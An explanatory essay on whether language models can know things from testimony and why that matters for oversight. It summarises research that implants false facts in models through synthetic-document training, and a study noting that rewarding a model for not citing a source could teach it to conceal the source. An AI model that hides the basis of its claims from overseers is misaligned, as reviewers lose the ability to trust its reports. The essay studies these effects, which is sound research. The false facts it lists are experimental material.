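# Can a language model know things from testimony, and why it matters for oversight

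## What testimony is, and how text reaches a language model

Testimony, in philosophy, is any statement that someone offers, or someone else takes, as a reason to believe what it says. A railway timetable is testimony, and so is a neighbour's remark that the shop has shut. Philosophers have argued since at least the eighteenth century about when believing such a statement gives a person knowledge. The question now also applies to large language models, which are programs that produce text after training on enormous quantities of human writing. Nearly all the information in a model's output comes from that writing, and people now learn a good deal from reading the output.

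A student asks a language model on what date David Hume died. The model answers 25 August 1776, which is correct, and she believes it. Joseph Black, a physician who attended Hume, wrote to Adam Smith on 26 August that Hume had died the afternoon before. The date passed from letters like that one into biographies, then into encyclopedias and web pages, some of which were presumably in the model's training text. A biographer who never met Hume can know the date by reading Black's letter, and a reader of the biography can know it too. But the student got the date from a program, and it is not obvious that the program knows anything, or even that it tells anyone anything. One could hold that she knows the date from the model, that she knows it from the people whose writing the model was trained on, or that she doesn't know it and only has a true belief.

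People ordinarily count what others tell them as something they can know. They will say they know their own birthdays because their parents told them, as Robin Hill remarks in *Communications of the ACM*, and nobody objects. Most philosophers also accept that people can learn this way. According to Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, they argue largely about how and when people learn from others, and hardly at all about whether they do. So if the student does not know the date, the reason must be something about the model or the way she relied on it.

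### Knowledge, luck and defeaters

If the student had guessed 25 August, she would have believed something true without knowing it. The traditional remedy is to require justification as well, meaning roughly that the believer has good grounds, and so to define knowledge as justified true belief. Edmund Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) showed that this is still not enough. In one of its examples, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president assures Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. The president's testimony is false, and Smith himself will get the job, but he also has ten coins in his pocket. His conclusion is therefore true, and he has good grounds for it. Gettier argues that Smith still does not know it, because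 what makes it true is the number of coins in his own pocket, and he does not know that number.

Philosophers have proposed many further conditions to rule out this sort of luck. One that suits testimony well is safety. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false, given how the believer formed it. Smith's belief is not safe, because with nine coins in his pocket he would have reasoned the same way and been wrong. Hume's date of death could not easily have been different, so the safety of the student's belief depends on whether asking that model that question could easily have left her with a wrong date.

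Whether Smith's belief is safe depends on facts she cannot see. A model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text, and the software around it usually picks among them partly at random. If the model gives 25 August a probability of 0.98 however she phrases the question, her belief is fairly safe. If it gives 25 August a probability of only 0.6, with most of the remainder on 26 August, the date at the head of Black's letter, she may see the same answer and form the same true belief, but she has been lucky. Safety has its critics and is only one candidate for what Smith lacks, but it is useful here because it picks out a property of the model's answers that somebody could measure by asking again.

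A person can also lose justification for a belief. Information that removes or weakens it is called a defeater. If the student opens a biography that gives 24 August, she has evidence that the model's date is wrong. If she learns instead that the model often makes up dates, she has less reason to accept its date but no evidence for another. Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, makes a related distinction between conditions that are strong evidence against a speaker's trustworthiness and conditions that merely cancel a hearer's right to presume it. A defeater can itself be defeated. If the student finds out that the biography's date is a misprint, her original justification returns. Careful statements of the theories below therefore refer to *undefeated* defeaters.

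### What the theories require of hearer and speaker

In *Of Miracles*, Hume held that nothing in the nature of a report connects it to the fact it reports. In his view, hearers trust witnesses because they have found by experience that reports usually match the facts, and they should trust them only as far as that experience goes. They should trust less when witnesses are few, contradict one another, or have an interest in what they affirm. He thought nobody would place any confidence in human testimony if experience had not shown that people remember tolerably well, tend to tell the truth, and feel shame when caught in a lie.

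The modern descendant of this view is reductionism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* formulates it as the view that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, that those reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony, and that she must have no undefeated defeater. The name comes from the idea that justification by testimony reduces to perception, memory and inference, with the speaker serving only as the subject of the hearer's evidence. She hears the statement, remembers how such statements have turned out, and infers that this one is probably true.

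Reductionists disagree about what the evidence has to show. Global reductionists say the hearer needs grounds for thinking that testimony in general is reliable. C. A. J. Coady argued in *Testimony* (1992) that nobody could have such grounds. To check what one person says about history or medicine, a hearer mostly has to consult other people, so the checking becomes circular or never ends, and no one has time to check a fair sample of such facts personally. The student, for example, cannot observe Hume's death and can confirm its date only through other documents.

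Fricker agrees that the global project is hopeless and thinks it unnecessary. What a hearer needs is evidence that *this* speaker is trustworthy about *this* statement, and Fricker defines that property exactly. A speaker S is trustworthy with respect to an utterance by which she asserts that P if and only if

1. the utterance is sincere, and
2. S is competent about P, meaning that if S were sincerely to assert that P on that occasion, P would be the case.

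Fricker holds that the hearer should always be assessing the speaker's sincerity and competence, though the assessment may be quick and largely unconscious. The hearer may assume the speaker is sincere as long as she is alert to signs of duplicity and finds none. She may assume competence only on matters about which people are nearly always right, such as their own names or what they had for breakfast. For everything else, she needs specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities and circumstances.

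A date from 1776 is not in the same category as what a speaker had for breakfast, so by this standard the student needs to know something about how reliably the model gets dates right. The sincerity condition is harder to apply, because Fricker's hearers detect insincerity in manner and tone of voice, which text on a screen mostly lacks. A sincere utterance also expresses what the speaker believes, so the condition applies to a model only if models have beliefs, and philosophers disagree about whether they do.

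Local reductionism also faces objections. Small children seem to learn from their parents without any evidence that their parents are reliable. A traveller who asks a stranger the way to her hotel seems justified in believing the answer, although she knows almost nothing about the stranger. Psychological evidence also suggests that people are poor at spotting false statements, in which case the monitoring that Fricker asks for may achieve little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes replies to all of these objections but leaves open whether the replies succeed.

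Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary and critic, argued in a 1764 work reprinted in *The Philosophy of Reid* that if trust came from experience, it would grow with experience, and the oldest and shrewdest people would be the most trusting. Instead, children believe everything until they meet with deceit, and experience then teaches them where to hold back. Reid concluded that trust is part of human nature. He called the tendency to believe what others say a "principle of credulity" and paired it with a "principle of veracity", which inclines people to say what they think, so that even great liars tell the truth far more often than they lie.

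Reid's successors, the anti-reductionists, hold that a hearer may believe what she is told unless she has an undefeated reason not to. Coady, one of them, added an argument from language: if a community's reports never matched the facts, an outsider could not work out what its words meant, so any language requires some general match between reports and facts. Tyler Burge, in "Content Preservation" (1993), stated the view as a principle of acceptance, on which a person is entitled to accept what someone presents to him as true, provided he understands it and has no stronger reason to refuse. *A Priori Testimony Revisited* (2013) finds that Burge's argument rests on two default entitlements, one to rely on one's own understanding of the message and one to rely on the rationality of its source.

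So anti-reductionism requires little of the hearer, but only because it assumes that speakers have an instinct for truth, as Reid held, or that they are rational, as Burge held. A language model may or may not have a similar trait, so the student cannot simply extend to it the trust that Reid allows her to place in people.

The standard complaint against anti-reductionism is that it licenses gullibility. Jennifer Lackey imagines a person who sees aliens drop a notebook, written in what looks like English, which reports that tigers have eaten some of their friends. The reader has no particular reason to doubt the report, but she also has no reason to think that the aliens write English or that the notebook isn't fiction, and Lackey concludes that she should not believe it. Defenders can reply that she may believe it, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*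 suggests that the two sides may just have different intuitions about how bad a vice gullibility is. The same article suggests that little separates Fricker from those anti-reductionists who also want the hearer to stay alert for warning signs; they may only be disagreeing over who gets to use the label. For the student, the theories differ mainly when she knows nothing about the model she is using. Lackey holds a hybrid view, on which the hearer needs enough positive reasons that relying on the speaker is not irrational, and the speaker must in fact be reliable.

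All of these theories treat a statement as something a hearer may draw a conclusion from or simply accept. Richard Moran thinks this leaves out the speaker's act. A review of his later book, *The Exchange of Words*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews opens with an example in which Sang-Hee says that the store closes early tonight, and her hearer changes his plans. On the assurance view Moran sets out in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, Sang-Hee takes responsibility for the truth of what she says, which makes her words a reason to believe it. The hearer's part is to recognise this and believe *her*, not just the sentence. Such a reason differs in kind from evidence, because nobody can give an assurance by accident, while a fingerprint is evidence that a man was in the room whether or not he meant to leave it.

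On this view, the speaker must be the kind of thing that can answer for a statement. Critics point to eavesdroppers. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and a stranger called Evelyn overhears. Your friend gave her no assurance, but if she knows as much about your friend as you do, it is hard to see why her belief would be any worse than yours. Álvarez and Espinosa (2024), in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios*, add that because speakers can always deceive, the view still has to explain when an assurance adequately supports a belief. Moran does distinguish giving someone a reason from giving her a good one, but once that difference depends on the speaker's competence and honesty, the view must again take reliability into account.

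Philosophers also disagree about where testimonial knowledge comes from. According to the transmission principle, a hearer can know something by testimony only if the speaker knows it. Its defenders argue that a speaker cannot pass on knowledge she does not have, just as nobody can remember what she never knew. Lackey rejects the principle in *Learning from Words* (2008), citing speakers who reliably report things they do not believe or know. On her account, hearers learn from what speakers say, and what matters is whether the statement is reliable.

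If the principle is right and the model knows nothing, the student does not know the date from the model's testimony, however accurate the model is. She might still know it the way people know the temperature from a thermometer, by having reason to think the model is usually right.

### Two routes for text

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose output depends on its input text and on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. People's writing can therefore influence an answer either by having changed the weights beforehand or by being part of the input.

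The first route is training. Software cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training procedure then adjusts the weights so as to raise the probability of the token that did come next. Formally, for a text made up of tokens *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, it reduces the sum

−log *p*(*x*₁) − log *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) − … − log *p*(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁).

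A page might contain the words "Hume died on 25 August 1776", with "25" treated as one token. If the model gives "25" a probability of 0.02, the term for that token is about 3.9 (using natural logarithms). If later adjustments raise the probability to 0.9, the term falls to about 0.1. Each adjustment is tiny and changes weights that also affect many other sentences. Training generally leaves the model with a tendency to continue certain texts in certain ways, rather than a separate record of the page, though a model can sometimes reproduce a passage word for word, especially one that occurred many times.

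No term in the sum measures whether a page is true or records who wrote it. If a page gives a date, training pushes the weights towards that date by the same arithmetic whether it is right or wrong. An author's name can make a difference only if it appears in the text, as one more string of tokens that helps to predict the others. When a model later gives the date with no document in its input, it makes a parametric claim, meaning one that it produces from its trained weights.

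The second route is the context, the text that the model receives when it answers. It includes the student's question, any instructions from the company that runs the service, the earlier part of the conversation, and the results of any tools, such as a calculator or a search engine. Retrieval means fetching documents and adding them to the context before the model answers. The context does not change the weights, so its influence ends with the conversation unless the software saves some of it for a later context or the developer uses it for training. A sentence in the context appears word for word, with its heading and its author's name if the page had them. The model seldom retains text from training in such detail.

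Both routes can contribute to a single answer. If the student's question triggers a search, the search may add a page from a biography to the context. The date in the answer may then depend on that page, on the weights, or on both, and she cannot tell which from the words "25 August 1776" alone.

After training a model to predict text, developers change its weights again, commonly using two kinds of signal. The first is human ratings. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict which answer they would prefer, then adjusts the first model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This makes answers more helpful and often more accurate, but it rewards what raters approve of, which matches the truth only as far as they can tell true answers from false ones. The second signal comes from tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems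 and coding. A program checks the model's solution or runs tests on its code, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely.

When a model is trained on answers that can be checked, success no longer depends on resembling what somebody wrote. How much the training still relies on testimony depends on the subject. A program can check a proof or a sum by itself, but to check the date of Hume's death it needs an answer key, and whoever wrote the key got the date from a book.

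### The model as hearer and as speaker, and oversight

In the student's case, the model is in a hearer's position towards Black, the biographers and web page authors, whose statements influenced it through its weights or its context. It is also in a speaker's position towards the student. Theories of testimony apply to each position separately and may yield different results. A reductionist will ask whether the model has any independent grounds for relying on its sources, and separately whether the student has any for relying on the model. Moran's view bears mostly on the model's position as a speaker. A person can take responsibility for what she writes, as Black did in his letter, but it is doubtful whether a model can.

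Whether the model must succeed as a hearer for the student to learn from it as a speaker depends on the transmission principle. If the principle is true, the student can know the date by the model's testimony only if the model knows it. The model has no access to 1776 except through what people wrote, so it would have to gain that knowledge as a hearer. If Lackey is right, the student might still learn the date from a model that fails entirely as a hearer, provided that its statements are reliable.

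The same positions occur in oversight, the work of checking, correcting and deciding whether to rely on an AI system. Some of this work checks more than the system's words, as when an engineer reruns the tests on code that a model has written. But much of it consists of reading what a model states, for instance that the tests passed or that it left the customer records alone, and deciding whether to believe it. A supervisor with more such statements than she can check is in much the same position as the student, except that more depends on her getting it right. If the student doubted the date of Hume's death, she could also consult Black's letter and two centuries of biography, whereas a supervisor reading a model's report of what it did an hour ago may have no earlier human report to consult.

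## Whether a model can believe what it has read

Most definitions of knowledge require belief. If the model that gave the student Hume's date of death has no beliefs, it does not know the date by those definitions. If the transmission principle is also true, the student cannot know the date from the model's testimony either.

The model's answer alone does not show that it believes what it says, because an actor can recite a date without believing it. With a person, we would look for other signs of the belief. Someone who believes that Hume died in August 1776 will also say that he died before the French Revolution, and won't switch to 1786 just because somebody looks doubtful. Researchers have tried to base tests for models on expectations like these. They can also examine a model's internal computations in far more detail than anyone can examine a human brain.

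### Definitions of knowledge applied to models

In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) took five definitions of knowledge from philosophy and worked out what each would require of a language model. They also surveyed 105 people, about half of whom called themselves philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. Respondents rated their agreement with each definition from 1 to 5. In the table, 4 and 5 count as agreement and 1 and 2 as disagreement.

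| Philosopher credited | What a model needs in order to know something true | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crispin Sartwell | It believes the statement and all that follows from it, and believes nothing that contradicts it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Robert Nozick | It believes the statement, and there is a justification that people can inspect | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
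| Timothy Williamson | The statement is in its store of knowledge, and knowledge has no definition in simpler terms | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Linda Zagzebski | It believes the statement only because it aims at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| J. L. Austin | It believes the statement, and the belief leads to other relevant beliefs that are probably true | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

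In this scheme, a model believes a statement if it gives the statement high confidence relative to the alternatives. For example, it would believe that Hume died on 25 August if it rated that date much more likely than the 24th or the 26th. The definition credited to Nozick is the traditional one that Gettier attacked, and Nozick is better known for a rival definition.

The two definitions with the most support across both groups, Nozick's and Zagzebski's, include belief, so most of these respondents would probably say that a model without beliefs knows nothing. But the survey is small, and its wording affected the results. Fierro and colleagues left out Sartwell's condition about consequences for brevity, so the philosophers who rejected that definition may have been rejecting the view that knowledge is just true belief. Asked directly whether language models know things now, 54% of philosophers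 said no and 11% yes, while 31% of computer scientists said no and 34% yes. When asked whether models could know things in theory, 24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists said yes. These opinions are from 2024 and concern much weaker models than today's.

Fierro and colleagues also tested the definitions on a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the fact that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur. It also answered that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do, which implies that platypuses are not mammals. The model therefore does not know that platypuses are mammals by Sartwell's definition, but it does by Austin's, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is true nearly all the time and rarely misleads anyone. It also passes the justification test, because it could explain step by step why platypuses count as mammals.

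Many people would give the same four answers, meaning only that mammals *generally* don't lay eggs. Nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs. Under a definition that strict, most humans would lack knowledge, so we learn little from a model's failure to meet it. The justification test may be too easy, since the explanation a model writes on request may not describe what led it to the answer.

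### Standards for a belief inside a model

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reject some critics' argument that a language model cannot know or believe anything because it only predicts the next token. They think the argument confuses what training rewards with how a system earns the reward. Evolution favored ancestors who reproduced, yet humans track the truth about some things because doing so helped those ancestors reproduce. A model might likewise track when people died because that helps it predict biographies. Herrmann and Levinstein do not conclude that models have beliefs. They propose four standards for judging whether something inside a model is enough like a belief to be called one, and a representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

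Researchers usually look for such a representation with a probe. While a model processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small, separate program that receives some of these numbers, but not the sentence itself, and classifies the sentence as true or false. Researchers fit the probe on sentences they already know to be true or false, then test it on others.

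Herrmann and Levinstein's first standard is accuracy. On matters the model should have right, given its training, the beliefs a probe reads off should mostly be true. Otherwise they would not help explain why the model performs well. (Herrmann and Levinstein deliberately leave aside whether the model had good grounds for those beliefs.) But accuracy shows only that something inside the model varies with truth on the test sentences. In earlier work, they took probes that had scored above 80% on common facts and tested them on sentences containing "not", such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve. The probes had evidently picked up some property that goes along with truth in simple affirmative sentences.

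A test for coherence would have caught that failure. If the representation marks "Hume died in 1776" as true, it should mark "Hume did not die in 1776" as false, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should make no difference. An investigator can test this without knowing the answers. For example, the representation should mark as true exactly one of "The number of stars in the Milky Way is even" and "The number of stars in the Milky Way is odd". But other properties are coherent too, so a probe that detected what most Westerners believe would pass many of the same tests.

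Uniformity means that the same representation works across subjects, so that a probe fitted on sentences about cities also works on dates of death. Investigators who don't know the answer to a question can use a probe to find out what a model believes about it only if the representation is uniform. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this standard is partly for the investigator's convenience. A model could track truth differently for each subject and still, in some sense, have beliefs. They also cite some evidence against uniformity. Researchers have found that the direction representing truth in a model's activations can differ between affirmative and negated statements about cities.

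Their last standard, use, requires the model to draw on the representation when it produces its output. To test this, a researcher can alter the activations to push the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, then ask the model what to take out in the rain. If it now recommends a newspaper, the representation affected its answer. Use seems the closest of the four standards to the ordinary idea of belief, because it rules out information in the activations that has no effect. It is also the hardest to test, because what a system does with a belief depends on its other goals. A liar, for example, may rely on the same accurate belief as an honest speaker but say the opposite.

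### Experiments with implanted facts

When a model gives a true answer, it is hard to tell a belief from some other property that correlates with truth. Researchers can separate the two by planting a false statement in what the model reads, which also lets them trace how that text affected the model.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts, nearly always one at a time, in the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Some were blatant, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Others were subtle technical errors, or invented versions of events from shortly before or after the model's training text ended. For each fact, another model wrote 40,000 documents, including news articles and textbook passages, that treated it as true. The researchers then trained Llama on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. For comparison,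 they tried stating the falsehood in the model's instructions, using the most effective of 20 prompts, and editing the weights directly with a method meant to swap one association for another.

To test whether a model would reason from a planted fact, the experiments used tasks that never mentioned it. One planted fact was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The tasks included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. The model trained on documents and the prompted model both usually reasoned from the false fact, though less so with egregious facts. Direct editing mostly failed. A model can also learn to repeat a claim without learning to use it. Training on many paraphrases of a single description, instead of on varied documents, worked about as well for direct questions but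 much less well for questions that depended on the fact indirectly.

The trained and prompted models differed more when challenged. Slocum and colleagues told each model that it had been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the planted fact, and had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. The prompted models often abandoned the planted fact, while the trained ones mostly kept affirming it, except for some of the egregious facts. A model instructed only to pretend that a fact was true did well on direct questions but poorly when told to scrutinise its answers, which suggests that the trained models were doing more than pretending.

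Giving a trained reasoning model more time to think made little difference either. It changed sides partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. This may reflect weak self-criticism more than firm belief, since, as Slocum and colleagues point out, developers may not have trained models to question what they already believe. Some of the beliefs were also inconsistent. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, yet called it false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it. By the standard of coherence, it is hard to say which law that model believed, though people also compartmentalise their beliefs.

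The internal evidence is mixed. Ordinary truth probes classified most planted facts as true in both the trained and the prompted models. But the prompted models often abandoned the same claims when challenged, so this classification is not enough to show that a model stably believes a claim. In a harder test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, trained probes to tell them apart, and tested each probe on a subject it had not seen. The probes detected most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the training text ended and three of the five about events shortly before. Detecting a false fact does not prove that the model disbelieved it, because the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probes may have picked up traces of that.

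Role-play offers another way to distinguish what a model says from what it believes. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained models to answer as historical figures and tested them on false statements those figures would have accepted, such as, for Darwin, that a luminiferous aether exists. For comparison, they used models with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. They measured the models' activations with probes, scaled so that 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. They also inserted a false statement as the model's own answer and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The results for Llama 3.3 70B were as follows.

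| Training | Shift towards "true" on the probe | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 sample answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Longer training on the character's outlook | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the probe figure for emergent misalignment comes from statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people who committed them, while the other two probe figures cover a wider range of topics. But the first two rows use the same kind of statement, and across them a model can go from defending few of its character's errors to defending most of them while the probe reading changes only a little, so resistance to challenge and internal truth readings evidently measure different things.

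Sturgeon and colleagues also found that prompting a model to play a character hardly changed its internal readings, whereas the prompts Slocum and colleagues used did. One likely reason is that a character prompt describes a person, while Slocum and colleagues' prompts asserted the falsehood as persuasively as possible.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe whatever claim appears in a marked slot in its context. They trained it on documents about many false facts, each preceded by the relevant fact in the slot, and then tested it with facts it had never seen. They counted a response as belief only if it was consistent with the fact and never mentioned the slot as the source. On simple questions, the rate of belief rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after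 10,000. Under pressure, the model abandoned these beliefs more easily than a model trained on only one fact did. Sutradhar and Roger also translated each model's activations into words as it processed a false claim in the slot, and found that terms such as "false" and "wrong" appeared much less often in the trained model than in the original.

They then rewarded the model for not mentioning the slot, and warned that this could teach it to keep quiet about the source without changing what it believes. Passing a test for belief is weaker evidence of belief once developers have trained the model to pass it.

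Two other findings count against a strong reading of these experiments. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed models' answers to direct questions but not their behaviour on practical tasks. Those subjects involve values more than an oven temperature does, which may explain why the results differ. *Layer of Truth* reports that a small amount of false text in further training can reverse a model's factual beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a belief has to be stable over time. If it does, it is doubtful that a model believes a fact that a few false pages can overturn, although most of the facts planted by Slocum and colleagues needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents to take hold.

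Hume's date of death is plausible and contradicts nothing else the model has read, except occasional misprints. Training text seems best able to produce something like belief in facts of this kind. A capable model probably does believe the date in the sense these researchers intend, which is that it behaves as if the date were correct. Whether it believes the date in the full sense is a philosophical question that more experiments of this type will not answer.

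### The library and the librarian

The psychologist Alison Gopnik regards language models as a cultural technology that, like the printing press, passes on what people have written and has no thoughts of its own. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald 2024) calls this view bibliotechnism. On this view, the student has consulted an unusual sort of library. Black and the biographers held the beliefs about Hume's death, and the model only passed their words on to her.

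Lederman and Mahowald think the library view can account for the new sentences a model produces, even though a library contains only sentences that somebody wrote. A photocopied page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare even if the copier ran by accident, because a chain of causes connects it to an author who meant him. A program that swaps the names in human sentences might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is new and false but still meaningful, since the words and structure came from people. Language models do something similar on a much larger scale. They respond to whatever makes human text intelligible and reproduce it in new combinations. Their sentences can therefore have what Lederman and Mahowald call derivative meaning, which requires no beliefs in the machine. This part of the defence relies on causal history. Ostertag, criticising a related account in *Language Models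 and Externalism*, argues that a word's history does not generally determine what it refers to.

The experiments with implanted facts raise a different problem for the library view. Training the model on forged documents changed its estimate of what ovens cost to maintain, whereas adding a forged cookbook to a library changes nothing in the other books. A defender of the library view could say that the model merely combined the forged documents with other text about hot ovens wearing out. That may be right, but much of what beliefs do in people is combine with other information to produce new conclusions.

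Lederman and Mahowald raise a separate problem about new names. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person, and then give true facts without revealing who it was. The model described "Marion Starlight", who sat on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and died on the scaffold in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. Yet presumably nobody in the training text had called him that, so no causal chain links the name to an earlier author who used it for him. In a second example, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts, which did not exist until the model drew them. Lederman and Mahowald had not tested how reliably models can do this, but assumed success to see what would follow.

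If the names do refer, a defender of the library view has to find a human whose intentions make them refer. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates.

- *The people who rated answers during training.* But models without that training also seem able to produce meaningful text, and probably new names as well.
- *The developers.* A thermometer can report a temperature that nobody has ever thought of, because its maker intended its readings to stand for temperatures. But suppose that one team builds a model as a chatbot and another builds the same model only to measure the probability of sentences. It would be odd if only the first model's words meant anything.
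- *The user who wrote the prompt.* But if a random process happened to generate the same prompt, the model's answer would still seem to be about Robespierre.
- *The reader.* Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising candidate. Its difficulty is that a reader can also find a sentence in marks that the wind has left in sand, and those marks mean nothing.

The simpler explanation, they suggest, is that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. They connect this with interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it is rational and has them. For anyone who gives interpretationism some credence, new names are some evidence that models have such states. Someone who thinks belief requires consciousness will not be persuaded. Even if the argument works, it is evidence of an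 intention about a name the model has just made up, which is very different from a belief about what happened in Edinburgh in 1776.

### Knowledge without full belief

Some philosophers think a person can know something without believing it. Colin Radford's "Knowledge—By Examples" (1966) describes a man who is sure that he has never learned any English history. Pressed to guess, he gives the right year for the death of Elizabeth I and gets several other dates right too. He had in fact learned them and forgotten doing so. Radford held that the man knows the dates but has too little confidence in his answers to believe them. If Radford is right, a model that reliably gives Hume's date because of what people wrote might also know it, whether or not it believes it. Critics can reply that the man believes the dates without realising it. But the experiments above test for roughly that undemanding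 sort of belief, so models might have it as well.

Williamson treats knowledge as basic instead of defining it as belief plus something else, and he explains belief in terms of knowledge. Roughly, to believe something is to act as if one knew it. Someone who knows a thing will still normally believe it, so his view may not be an easier way to the same conclusion. The version that Fierro and colleagues apply to models requires only that a statement be in the model's "knowledge bank". They concede that if the bank is the whole model, the model knows whatever it outputs, and that nobody had yet found a separate component for knowledge. The large majorities against this definition in their survey may therefore reflect its wording more than a considered rejection of Williamson's view.

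We could still say, in a modest sense, that a model knows the date if training has enabled it to give the right answer reliably, however someone phrases the question, and to use the date correctly where it matters. In this sense, a model that denies any knowledge of DNA while playing Darwin still knows about DNA, because it still has the ability when the role-play ends. The model trained on false recipes does not know how hot an oven should be for cakes, however firmly it insists on 450°F.

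A defender of the transmission principle could accept that the student inherits this modest kind of knowledge. But a search engine that looks up dates in an accurate table would also have it, and many people who rely on a search engine would hesitate to say that it knows when Hume died.

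## Learning from training text, judged as learning from testimony

Even if the model believes that Hume died on 25 August 1776, it may not know it. Philosophers of testimony have described what a human hearer needs, beyond belief, in order to know something, and we can ask whether training gives a model the same things.

*Testimony and the Infant/Child Objection* (Lackey 2005) states anti-reductionism as three conditions: the hearer bases her belief on the content of what the speaker said, the testimony is reliable, and the hearer has no undefeated defeaters. Some anti-reductionists also require her to be alert to defeaters, and reductionists require her to have positive reasons for trust. The case for the model below covers all of these conditions.

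1. The model believes that Hume died on 25 August 1776 because its sources said so.
2. Those sources were reliable about when Hume died.
3. The model has no undefeated reason to doubt the date, and would have responded to one if it had met one.
4. The model had positive reasons to trust those sources, and these reasons did not ultimately rest on testimony.
5. So the model knows the date by testimony.

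An anti-reductionist can leave out the premise about positive reasons. The argument may also work for Hume's date but fail for another fact, because much of it is about particular sources and what they said.

### Text that nobody addressed to a model

Very few of the people who wrote the training text wrote it for a language model. The nearest human case is reading a private diary. Suppose a neighbour of Hume's recorded the date of his death in a diary she meant nobody to see, and a historian finds it two centuries later. On Moran's assurance view, the neighbour gave nobody her word, so the historian has only evidence. But the historian plainly can learn the date from the diary, and the entry is testimony if testimony includes whatever a reader takes as a reason to believe what it says. The fact that most writers weren't addressing the model is therefore a serious obstacle only on the assurance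 view.

A bigger difference is that the historian reads the entry, understands it and accepts it, whereas a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights. People also pick up beliefs without deciding to, so the lack of a decision may not matter much. But Lackey's condition requires the belief to rest on the *content* of the testimony. If the person who found the diary could not read English but had a good memory for shapes, she could copy out the entry on request and still have no belief about Hume. Whether a model resembles her or the historian depends on how training stores a fact.

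### How training fixes a fact

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted invented passages, including one about the fortieth government of Mars, into the training of OLMo, a model whose developers publish its training data and intermediate versions. They inserted some passages ten times in identical wording, some ten times in different wordings, and some only once, with 100 training steps between exposures. They then tracked the probability the model gave to the right words in sentences copied from a passage, in paraphrases of those sentences, and in sentences that combined several of the passage's facts.

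Each exposure raised the probability almost at once, but it fell again as training continued on other text. The model learned a fact when these small gains accumulated faster than they faded. Chang and colleagues think this explains why models do badly on facts that few pages mention. The gains were largest for copied sentences and smallest for sentences that combined facts. Identical repetition produced bigger gains than paraphrase, but those gains faded faster, and the two were about equal by the end of the experiment. When the model was trained on varied wordings of a passage, it did almost as well on paraphrased sentences as on copied ones.

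Frequency has the same effect in ordinary training text. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) estimated how often facts occurred in OLMo's training text and found that this strongly predicted whether the model could recall them. But in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), repeating the same words improved performance for only about 20 exposures, after which it fell sharply. With paraphrases, performance kept improving until about 40 exposures. The benefit of paraphrase appeared only in models with at least seven billion weights, and it nearly disappeared when each training step included more text on other subjects.

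Rephrasing matters more when the model has to apply the fact. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as one called Pangolin that answers in German. They then asked it questions as if it were one of these chatbots, without repeating the description. After training on 300 copies of each description, the model behaved correctly at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% for a model without this training, a difference the researchers attributed to noise. After training on 300 paraphrases of each, it behaved correctly 17% of the time. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports a similar pattern. A model trained on one repeated sentence could recall the fact and recognise a paraphrase of it, but was much worse at applying it. Training on varied questions and restatements helped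 the model apply the fact, even without any examples of applying it.

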